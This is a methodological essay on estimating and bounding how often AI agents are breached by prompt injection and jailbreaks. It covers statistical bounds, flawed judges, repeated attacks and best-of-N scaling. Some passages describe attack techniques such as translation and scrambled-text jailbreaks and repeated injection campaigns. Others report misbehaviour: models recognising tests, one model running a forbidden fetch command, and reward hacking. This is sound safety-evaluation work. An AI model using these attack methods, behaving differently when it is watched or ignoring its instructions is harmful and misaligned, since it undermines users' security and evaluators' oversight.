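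breach rate per task = attack prevalence × share of attacks that the agent reads × breach rate per attack read

Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an attack, the agent reads 60% of those attacks, and the breach rate per attack read is at most 1%. Then the expected number of breaches is at most six per 10 million tasks.

Prevalence is usually the least certain of the three factors. The most direct way to measure it is to have people check a random sample of real tasks for attacks. The rule of three also applies here, so reviewers who find no attacks in 30,000 tasks can say with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below one in 10,000. Reviewing that many tasks takes a lot of work, and for an email agent it requires reading customers' mail.

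It takes less work to run an automatic detector over all traffic and correct for its errors. Suppose the detector flags 600 of the email company's 2 million tasks, and reviewers confirm that 150 of the flagged tasks contain attacks. The company also plants known attacks in test accounts, and the detector catches 75% of them. The estimated total is then 150/0.75, or 200 attacks, which is one in every 10,000 tasks.

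The accuracy of the correction depends on how closely the planted attacks resemble real ones. If the company also protects the agent with the same detector, the injections it misses are more likely to succeed, so the prevalence count leaves out the attacks that matter most.

Prevalence and breach rate must also refer to attacks of the same quality. Most of the injections that Google found on the public web were pranks, experiments or search promotion, whereas Anthropic's scenarios contain high-quality attacks. Multiplying a count of all injections by the success rate of high-quality ones overstates the risk. Splitting both figures by type of attack gives a better estimate. If 190 of the 200 attacks are crude and succeed 0.01% of the time, while 10 are skilled and succeed 1% of the time, the average breach rate is about 0.06%.

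Prevalence also differs from one user to another. A finance director's inbox may have a hundred times the prevalence of an intern's.

### Tasks unlike the real ones

Counting scenarios gives a bound for new scenarios like the ones Anthropic's team chose to build. Those 129 environments are not a random sample of what people do in a browser. If 30 of them involved webmail, a company whose agent reads only webmail would have 30 relevant scenarios and a bound of 9.5%.

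The test and the deployment may contain the same kinds of task in different proportions. If no kind of task is more than *w* times as common in deployment as in the test, the breach rate in deployment is at most *w* times the rate in the test. For example, if a company has a bound of 0.3% on the test's breach rate and *w* is 5, the bound for deployment is 1.5%. If some kind of task occurs in deployment but never in the test, *w* is infinite and the test supports no bound. The company can estimate *w* by sorting a sample of its deployment logs and all of its trials into the same categories, though it will only find mismatches in categories it thought to use.

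Small changes in a test can shift the measured rate. The security firm Gray Swan built a prompt injection benchmark with government institutes in Britain and the United States. In the version that Anthropic reported in July, single attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The rate was 0.4% after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and Gray Swan ran the model with its standard blocking classifiers on.

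Some kinds of task are missing from safety tests because they are expensive to test. The Fable 5.1 system card says that Anthropic's automated audit of model behaviour has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, and that outside evaluators, not these internal tests, caught several recent incidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced wider testing, with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but acknowledged that the testing still has limits.

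### A judge that misses breaches

In large tests, a program or another language model usually judges whether each trial ended in a breach. If this judge misses some breaches, a test with no flagged breaches bounds only the rate of breaches that the judge would flag. To bound the rate of all breaches, the analyst has to divide that bound by the judge's sensitivity, the share of real breaches that it flags. A sensitivity of 80% raises the email company's bound from 0.30% to 0.37%, and a sensitivity of 50% raises it to 0.60%.

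Judges can disagree widely about how often an attack succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges on eight kinds of jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. For attacks that translate the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, the measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 62.7% with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7% with a language model following written scoring instructions.

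Many of the extra successes were probably false. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. That error overstates the breach rate, which is safer than understating it. The opposite error appeared with an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction. The classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while the language model counted 56. A tester who relied on the classifier would have reported an upper bound of 2% on the breach rate, while the language model's count gives an estimate of 37%.

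When judges disagree, testers need independent reference labels for individual responses to determine which judge is wrong, Nguyen and colleagues write. A clean test has no flagged breaches to check, so testers can instead read a random sample of the trials that the judge passed. They can also switch off the agent's safeguards, collect breaches that people have confirmed, and see how many the judge flags.

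The sensitivity is then an estimate with its own uncertainty. If the judge flags 45 of 50 confirmed breaches, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% lower bound is 80%. A cautious analyst divides by 80%. The two 95% bounds then both hold at least 90% of the time.

Dividing by an average sensitivity works only if the confirmed breaches resemble the ones the agent would commit in deployment. A checking program like Anthropic's may detect almost every case of the harm its designer had in mind, such as a file arriving at the attacker's address, but it will miss an agent that leaks the same file by a route nobody anticipated.

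### A changed model or a different set of tools

The 0/129 result comes from one model in one product, Claude Cowork, with auto mode on. Cowork always scans incoming content for injections, even when auto mode is off, but Anthropic left scanning without auto mode out of the comparison. A company whose staff use Cowork without auto mode therefore has no measured rate for its configuration. The 3.70% figure is probably too high for that configuration, and the 0/129 result doesn't apply to it.

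The model named in a test or deployment may not be the one handling a request. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a possible cybersecurity or biology risk, it can pass the request from Fable 5.1 to an older model. In the later browser test without safeguards against injection, 11% of attempts fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, and those attempts produced 20 of the 29 breaches. The breach rate was about 17% in those attempts and about 0.9% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole session. If a customer's tasks triggered this fallback 30% of the time and both breach rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 5.6% instead of 2.6%. The one breach of auto mode in the later test, against Fable 5, also followed a fallback to Opus 4.8.

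Testers can also get the configuration wrong. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in its coding and computer-use tests had used a mode in which the model reasons before it acts. A default setting had changed without the testers noticing.

Models also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, less than four months after the Opus 5 card. A company that always moves to the newest model would by then be running an agent that none of the figures above describe. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of model evaluation and safety, calls for tests locked to a stated version and attempt budgets set in advance.

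After a change of model, tools, permissions or safeguards, earlier trials without failures can at most inform a Bayesian prior. A quick first check is to rerun the scenarios that the agent failed when its safeguards were off, which would take 110 attempts for Opus 5. The rerun might show that something has become worse, but it can't provide a new bound, because the testers would have chosen those scenarios based on their earlier results.

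### Models that recognise a test

An agent that can tell a test from real use may be more careful in the test. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of the trials as tests and never commits a breach in them. Only the remaining trials are informative about real use, so the analyst divides the bound by 1 − *a*. If the email agent recognises 40% of its 1,000 trials, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. If it recognises 99%, only ten informative trials remain and the exact bound is 26%.

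Measuring *a* is hard. One method is to count how often the model mentions a suspicion that it is being tested. Opus 5 did so less often than three other recent Claude models, and Anthropic does not know why. Anthropic also analysed the model's internal activity and found cases where the model was aware of a grader but did not mention it, so a count of stated suspicions gives only a lower limit on *a*.

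Models may also mistake real work for a test. During internal use, a near-final version of Opus 5 fetched a web page with a command that its instructions forbade. Anthropic's readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it was speculating about how a grader would see this, although it was not in training. If models sometimes make this mistake, some of their behaviour in deployment will resemble their test behaviour, which makes the correction above too large, but it isn't safe to rely on that.

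A more practical approach is to build trials from recorded real sessions and compare them with ordinary trials. If the agent commits more breaches in the realistic set, the gap shows roughly how much the ordinary trials understate the breach rate. If the agent commits no breaches in either set, there is no gap to measure.

### The limit of testing from the outside

An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test is a special case of a wider problem. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) studies latent context conditioning, in which a model's behaviour depends on a hidden trigger that is rare in testing and common in deployment. Without the trigger, the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one. The trigger need not involve deceit. For example, a self-driving car's test data may contain very little snow, while its buyer lives where it snows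 on nearly every trip.

Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share in deployment, and L the difference in average loss between triggered and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tester draws m random test inputs and sees only the outputs, then any method of estimating the risk in deployment will, in the worst case, have an average error of at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

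Suppose the email agent always commits a breach when an attack is written in Portuguese. One test email in 10,000 is in Portuguese, but a new customer in Lisbon receives 10% of its attacks in that language. The agent has about a 90% chance of committing no breaches in 1,000 trials. If it commits none, the company will report an upper bound of 0.3%, but the true breach rate for the new customer is at least 10%. The formula gives a minimum average error of 2.3 percentage points, whatever statistical method the company uses.

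The tester needs about 3/ε random trials, or 30,000 in this example, to have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. This is the rule of three again, applied to the trigger instead of the breach.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it is not evidence that any particular model has such a trigger. It is also much weaker against testers who choose their inputs based on earlier results, because the guaranteed error for them is at most εL/4, which is tiny when ε is small. To make a trigger that is common in deployment but that these testers cannot find, Srivastava has to assume that someone in deployment holds secret information, such as a cryptographic key, that the testers lack.

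Looking inside the model can help, but guaranteeing an accurate estimate this way takes many samples. With a probe that detects the trigger with a quality of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, by Srivastava's formula about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the risk to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, though fewer may do in practice. For most companies it is easier to raise ε by drawing test inputs from real use. For example, a company that had looked at the Lisbon customer's mail would have written some trials in Portuguese.

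### A checklist

An analyst can go through these checks before multiplying a bound by anything.

| Check | Sign of a mismatch | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the trials independent? | With safeguards off, breaches pile up in a few scenarios | Use the effective sample size, or count scenarios |
| Did the agent read the attack? | Logs show trials in which it never opened the malicious content | Leave those trials out |
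| How common are attacks in real use? | Every trial contains an attack, but few real tasks do | Multiply by prevalence and by the share of attacks that the agent reads |
| Are the tasks the same? | A kind of task that is common in the logs is rare or absent in the test | Bound each kind separately, or multiply by *w* |
| Does the judge catch breaches? | People find breaches in trials that the judge passed | Divide by the lower bound on its sensitivity |
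| Is it the same system? | Versions, tools, settings or fallback rates differ between the test and the logs | Test the deployed configuration |
| Does the agent recognise the test? | It mentions being tested, or commits more breaches in realistic trials | Divide by the share of trials that it takes for real |
| Could there be a hidden trigger? | Early breaches in deployment share a feature that the test lacked | Add trials with that feature and compute a new bound |

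## Scale the bound by the number of exposures

Once the trials match the exposures, an analyst can use the breach rate to estimate the number of breaches. For a deployment of N exposures, the analyst can calculate a ceiling on the expected count, the chance of at least one breach, and a predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. The main example here is an agent that commits no breaches in 1,000 trials and then faces 1 million exposures of the same kind.

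### The ceiling on the expected count

If every exposure has a breach rate of p, the average number of breaches is N × p. Replacing p with its upper bound gives the ceiling:

1,000,000 × 0.299% = about 2,990 breaches

The true average may be far lower, since agents with much lower breach rates would usually pass the same test.

| True breach rate | Chance of a clean test of 1,000 trials | Average breaches in 1 million exposures | Chance of at least one breach |
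| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.299% | 5% | 2,990 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% |

The test barely distinguishes the last three rows, although their averages differ by a factor of 100.

The actual count can also exceed the ceiling. If the breach rate were exactly 0.299%, the count would vary around 2,990 with a standard deviation of about 55, and would exceed 2,990 about half the time. This variation hardly matters in a large deployment, but it matters in a small one. The email company's ceiling for 200 attacks is 0.6 breaches, and at that rate about 12% of years would have two or more.

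To bound the actual number of breaches, the company can calculate a prediction limit. Suppose its 1,000 trials and the next 200 attacks contain two breaches in total, and each of the 1,200 is equally likely to be a breach. The chance that both fall among the 200 attacks is 200/1,200 × 199/1,199, or 2.8%. Since this is below 5%, the company can predict at most one breach at 95% confidence. It can't rule out one breach, because a single breach would fall among the 200 attacks 17% of the time. The confidence level applies to the test and the year together. If the company repeated both many times, its prediction would fail at most 5% of the time. For 1 million exposures, the prediction limit is again about 2,990, because uncertainty about the rate is much larger than the chance variation in the count.

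### The chance of at least one breach

If the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Substituting the upper bound for p gives a ceiling on this chance. For 1 million exposures the ceiling is practically 100%, so the clean test offers no reassurance. The ceiling stays below 50% only if the deployment is less than about a quarter the size of the test, which here means at most 231 exposures.

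When N × p, the average number of breaches, is well below 1, it also closely approximates the chance of at least one breach. An average of 0.1 breaches means a chance of 9.5%. The approximation fails as the average approaches 1. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it in a footnote to a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output, and get a probability of 1. The average is one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one is 63%, so more than a third of days would have none.

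### The predictive distribution

A predictive distribution combines uncertainty about the breach rate with the luck of the deployment, and it needs a prior for the rate. Under the uniform prior, the agent's chance of handling the next exposure safely after n clean trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2), a result that Laplace derived in the 18th century. If it succeeds, that exposure counts as one more clean trial, so its chance at the following one is (n + 2)/(n + 3). Multiplying N of these fractions together cancels nearly everything and leaves

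chance of no breaches in N exposures = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

For 1,000 trials and 1 million exposures, the formula gives 1,001/1,001,001, or about 0.1%. When the deployment is the same size as the test, it gives roughly 50%. An analyst with a uniform prior should therefore see a roughly even chance that an agent that completed 1,000 trials without a breach will commit one in its next 1,000 exposures.

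The analyst can get the whole distribution by drawing a breach rate from the updated prior, drawing a count of breaches at that rate, and repeating both steps many times. The table gives the results for the three priors used earlier, including the invented one with a mean of 1%.

| Predicted breaches in 1 million exposures | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Invented prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
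| Average | 998 | 500 | 99 |
| Median | 692 | 227 | 0 |
| Middle 90% of outcomes | 51 to 2,990 | 2 to 1,920 | 0 to 570 |
| Chance of no breaches | 0.1% | 3.2% | 50% |

The choice of prior changes the chance of no breaches by a factor of 500, which is even more than it changes the average. Under the invented prior, the most likely outcome is no breaches, but the average is 99, almost all of which comes from a small probability that the breach rate is fairly high. A company therefore has to report both figures to show the good chance of a year without breaches and the full expected loss.

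These distributions assume that the test matched the deployment, so they are too narrow if it did not. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts with outcomes at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. To express the comparison as ratios, they used the Jeffreys average, which stays above zero even when no cases are seen.

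Williams and colleagues' forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate they later measured. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a kind of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and measured 35.2. At those rates, 1 million replies would contain 352 cases rather than the predicted 17. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the tools the model could use. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

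### The 3N rule

The same arithmetic gives the test size a deployment needs. To expect at most one breach in N exposures, the breach rate must be at most 1/N. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most p takes about 3/p clean trials, meaning trials without a breach. For p = 1/N, that is 3N, so a deployment with 1 million exposures needs about 3 million clean trials. If one breach occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7N trials.

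The email company needs about 600 clean trials to cover its 200 attacks, and it already has 1,000. To make the same claim about accidents in its 2 million ordinary tasks, it would need 6 million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. Covering one day of that traffic would require 7.5 billion clean trials.

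Showing that breaches will average at most one is still a modest claim, because an average of one means a 63% chance of at least one breach. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any breach over N exposures is at most 5%, testers need about 58N clean trials, or 58 million for 1 million exposures.

The 3N rule therefore requires a test three times as large as the deployment it covers. That is practical when exposures are rare, as with attacks on the email agent, but impossible for most widely used products, which need other kinds of evidence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, the range that matters for a deployment of a million exposures or more.

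### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Counting breaches ignores how likely each trial was to produce one. A trial with a 10% chance of a breach and a trial with a one-in-a-billion chance count the same if neither produces one. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance for each query and call it the elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values in a larger deployment. Their method has five steps.

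1. Draw a sample of test queries from the same source as the deployment queries.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p. If the model's word-by-word probabilities are available, the analyst can calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly. Otherwise the analyst runs the query many times and counts.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
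4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line for many distributions.

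In an invented example, the line from a test of 1,000 queries puts the riskiest 1 in 100 at an elicitation probability of one in a million and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in queries divides −ln p by 1.5. Dividing again gives 6.1 for the riskiest query in 10,000 (a probability of about 0.2%) and 4.1 for the riskiest in 100,000 (about 1.7%). The test may well have contained no harmful output, yet extending the line predicts that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that produces harm about once in 60 tries. The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the line divided −ln p by 1.7 at each step from the same point, the probability for the riskiest query in 100,000 would be about 4%.

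Jones and colleagues call this maximum the worst-query risk. The expected count is instead the sum of the elicitation probabilities over all deployment queries. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets a single response, using the test's distribution for ordinary queries and the fitted line for extreme ones.

In their main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which are now several generations old. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed answer for each topic, which takes little compute but doesn't count answers that give the same information in different words.

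The forecasts of the worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

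The forecast was too low 34% of the time, and for safety, underestimates are the dangerous errors. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time, so typical queries are a poor guide to the worst one.

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to an agent's. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer writes for a product) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error was much smaller, at 0.06 orders of magnitude. But a model's multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what it does as an agent with real tools.

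To apply the method to an agent, testers would have to run each scenario many times. The ten attempts per scenario in Anthropic's browser test would be too few, because a scenario with a 1% breach rate would show no breach in ten attempts about 90% of the time. But only the highest scores affect the forecast, so testers could stop early on scenarios that look safe and use the remaining runs on the risky ones.

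### When the forecast is too low

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source and that nobody changes their queries in response to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, and they didn't test deployments as large as those that large companies run.

A forecast can fail even without an adversary. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven open models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true maximum probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not reliably better for larger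 models.

Forty-four prompts is a very small test, and picking each model's worst deployment size makes the errors look larger. In another experiment, with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast was too high on average for four of five risk scores. So the bias has no fixed direction that an analyst could correct for.

They show mathematically that forecasts can be too low because the test happens to miss a rare kind of query that appears in deployment, like the Portuguese emails in the earlier example. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, and no fitting method can recover the missing ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its ordinary scores better predict its worst ones. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14, respectively, in their two main experiments, which tested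 a model guarding a password and an agent crossing a grid with traps.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Measuring rare harmful outputs takes many repeated runs, and a single run can be very misleading. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

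To find such outputs with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, and draw responses from that version. Each harmful response then gets a weight:

weight = probability of the response under the original model / its probability under the unsafe version

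The sum of these weights, divided by the number of all responses drawn, estimates the original model's probability of a harmful output.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten. In 500 responses, the unsafe version produces about 50 harmful ones. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 responses from the original model would produce no harmful ones 95% of the time, and the analyst could then report only an upper bound of 0.6%, which is 60 times the true rate.

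Real weights vary from response to response, and a few very large ones can dominate the estimate. This gets worse the more the unsafe version differs from the original. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or let the unsafe version write only the opening words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then apply them to every request.

Their estimates generally matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The plain-sampling estimates were themselves imprecise for rare outputs, since ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%.

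Angell and colleagues also used the method to test the effect of wording. They had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's harm probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewrite. The rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for the same question in other words.

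They then used 30% of the rewritten requests to accurately predict the highest harm probability among the other 70%. But they split the rewrites at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests, which would make prediction easier. They also did not extrapolate beyond the observed probabilities, so their forecast excludes any query riskier than those in the test. Forecasting for a much larger deployment therefore still requires an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues.

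Liu and colleagues later compared the method with their own, weighted ensemble sampling, which draws only from the original model. Their method pauses partway through the responses, copies those that seem to be heading towards harm and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weights so that the estimate remains correct on average. The errors in the table are for the average of five runs of 1,024 samples each on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the typical error that the standard formula predicts for the same number of plain samples.

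| Type of request | Harm probability from 10,000 plain samples | Error of Angell and colleagues' method | Error of weighted ensemble sampling | Typical error of plain sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

At these probabilities, neither method clearly beats plain sampling. The comparison may also be unfair to Angell and colleagues. For disinformation, only 2.3% of the responses their method drew in this test from the version of the model meant to be unsafe were harmful, a slightly smaller share than from the original model.

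The special methods are more useful for rarer outputs. Liu and colleagues also had a very small model write stories, one of which turned toxic with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. With 14,336 plain samples, about 84% of runs would produce no toxic story. The method of Angell and colleagues missed in only 11% of runs, and its estimates were 35% too high on average. The best version of weighted ensemble sampling was within 1% on average. Individual runs of both methods varied by more than the probability being estimated, so a single run could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

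Importance sampling can also give inaccurate estimates if the definition of a breach changes after the test. Liu and colleagues loosened the threshold for toxicity and reused the old samples. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low because its samples concentrated on the original kind of failure, while weighted ensemble sampling was off by 1% to 14%.

Most companies that deploy agents could not use importance sampling themselves, because it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It also relies on an automated judge. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before they answer. They outline a way of extending it to longer conversations by multiplying the probability ratios from every turn. Over the hundreds of steps an agent takes, even small differences between the two models would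 compound, and a handful of runs could determine the whole estimate.

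## Account for repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p and none affects another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

This applies the earlier formula for at least one breach in N exposures to one campaign. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. At the email agent's upper bound of 0.3%, the ceiling rises with the number of attempts as follows.

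| Attempts in the campaign | Ceiling on the chance of a breach |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3.0% |
| 40 | 11% |
| 200 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

The last row follows from the definition of the upper bound. If no attack succeeds in a test, whatever its size, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did could still have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each of the email company's 200 attacks a year is a campaign of 40 emails, the upper bound rises from 0.6 successful attacks a year to about 23.

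Repeating a harmful request can work even when the attacker doesn't change it. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, without any jailbreak, and none of their three judges counted a success. When they drew 100 responses to each request, the language-model judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of those successes may be false, because more responses give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless responses, those errors alone would produce the same 50%.

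### When some targets are weaker than others

The formula assumes that attempts succeed at the same rate on every target, where a target is whatever the attacker tries repeatedly, such as an inbox, a test scenario or a harmful request. Rates differ between real targets, so the formula overstates the average chance of success.

To see why, let target i have a fixed rate pᵢ, and let p̄ be the average rate. The curve (1 − x)^k bends upwards, so it never falls below its tangent at p̄:

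(1 − pᵢ)^k ≥ (1 − p̄)^k − k(1 − p̄)^(k−1) × (pᵢ − p̄)

The differences pᵢ − p̄ average to zero over all targets, so the last term disappears. The average chance of surviving k attempts is therefore at least (1 − p̄)^k, and the average chance of a breach is at most 1 − (1 − p̄)^k. For two attempts, the gap between the average chance of a breach and this upper bound equals the variance of the rates.

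Suppose 10 of 100 inboxes have a breach rate of 3% per attempt and the other 90 are immune, for an average of 0.3%. After 40 attempts at each inbox, the attacker has breached about 7, whereas the formula predicts 11. After 200 attempts each, the attacker has breached all 10 vulnerable inboxes instead of the predicted 45, and can breach no more.

The ceilings in the table above therefore hold for an attacker who picks inboxes at random, but not for one who knows which inboxes are weak, because 40 attempts at a weak inbox succeed 70% of the time. They also don't protect against an attacker who will settle for any inbox. Sending one email to each of the 100 inboxes has a 26% chance of at least one success, whether or not the inboxes have equal success rates.

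### A check against the Opus 5 results

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes two prompt injection tests, one for coding and one for computer use, in which the model operates a graphical interface. Shade, an automated tool made by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts per scenario. For both tests, the card reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, which is enough to check the formula. The table gives results for models that reason before acting, with and without probes that scan incoming content for injections. Claude Mythos 5 is another Anthropic model.

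| Test | Model | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached, if rates were equal | Scenarios breached in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Opus 5 | Off | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | On | 0.18% | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | Off | 0.45% | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | On | 0.41% | 22 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | Off | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
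| Computer use | Opus 5 | On | 0.25% | 6 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The formula predicts too many breached scenarios in every row, and the error is largest in computer use. There, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one scenario, where the breach rate was therefore 7.5% (15 of 200). An attacker who starts with that scenario has an even chance of success within nine attempts, compared with about 130 at the average rate. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed, which puts an upper bound of 1.5% on the breach rate.

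In the coding test, the probes cut the number of scenarios breached from 13 to 4, but the average success rate in those 4 stayed just under 2%. In the computer use test, they roughly halved the success rate in the one weak scenario, to 3.5%. That reduction would help against an attacker who makes one attempt, but one who makes 200 would still succeed more than 99.9% of the time. For Mythos 5, the probes slightly lowered the share of successful attempts, but the number of breached scenarios rose. With only about 35 successes in each run, the increase may be due to chance, but it shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions.

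Differences between scenarios may be only part of the explanation. Shade had already adjusted its attacks to these scenarios. If it also repeats an injection that has worked, successes would be concentrated in a few scenarios even if all were equally hard at the start. The totals are not enough to separate the two effects.

Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark provides another check, with fewer attempts. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Assuming equal rates, the predicted success rate within 15 attempts is 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. For Opus 5, the predicted rate is 3.0% and the measured rate was 2.0%.

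### Predict success at larger budgets

To predict what an attacker could do with more attempts than the testers made, an analyst needs the full distribution of success rates across targets. Analysts often assume that each target's rate comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution. The number of successes in a fixed number of attempts then follows a beta-binomial distribution. The beta distribution also serves as a prior in Bayesian estimates, but here it describes real differences between targets.

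Under this model, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after j failures is α/(α + β + j). It falls as failures accumulate, because the targets that have survived are mostly the hard ones. Multiplying the chances of surviving each attempt gives the share of targets still unbroken after N attempts:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

For large N, this is close to C × N^(−α), where C is a constant that depends on α and β. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−α).

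An α of about 0.21 and a β of about 38 reproduce both coding figures for Opus 5 without probes. With these values, 1,000 attempts per scenario would breach about 20 of the 40 scenarios, and 2,000 would breach about 23. If all scenarios had the same breach rate, practically all 40 would be breached in both cases. Each further tenfold increase in attempts would leave 62% of the remaining scenarios unbreached. Two parameters can usually match two numbers, so the match is no evidence that the model is right.

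The better evidence comes from jailbreaks. In 2024 John Hughes and colleagues introduced best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, until the model answers one version. For most models, the average success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts. This was puzzling, because the chance that every attempt at one request fails should shrink exponentially, which is much faster.

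Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) resolved the puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They found the exponential pattern for each of 159 harmful requests, and proved that the average across requests follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). This requires enough very hard requests, in the right proportions. A beta distribution has this shape, with b equal to α. Llama 3 8B was an exception among the models Hughes and colleagues tested. The attack succeeded on every request within the available attempts, so the model had no group of very hard requests, and the attack's success rate rose faster than a power law.

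Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the model into a forecasting method called SABER. The analyst makes n attempts at each request, fits α to the counts of successes, and computes

success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α

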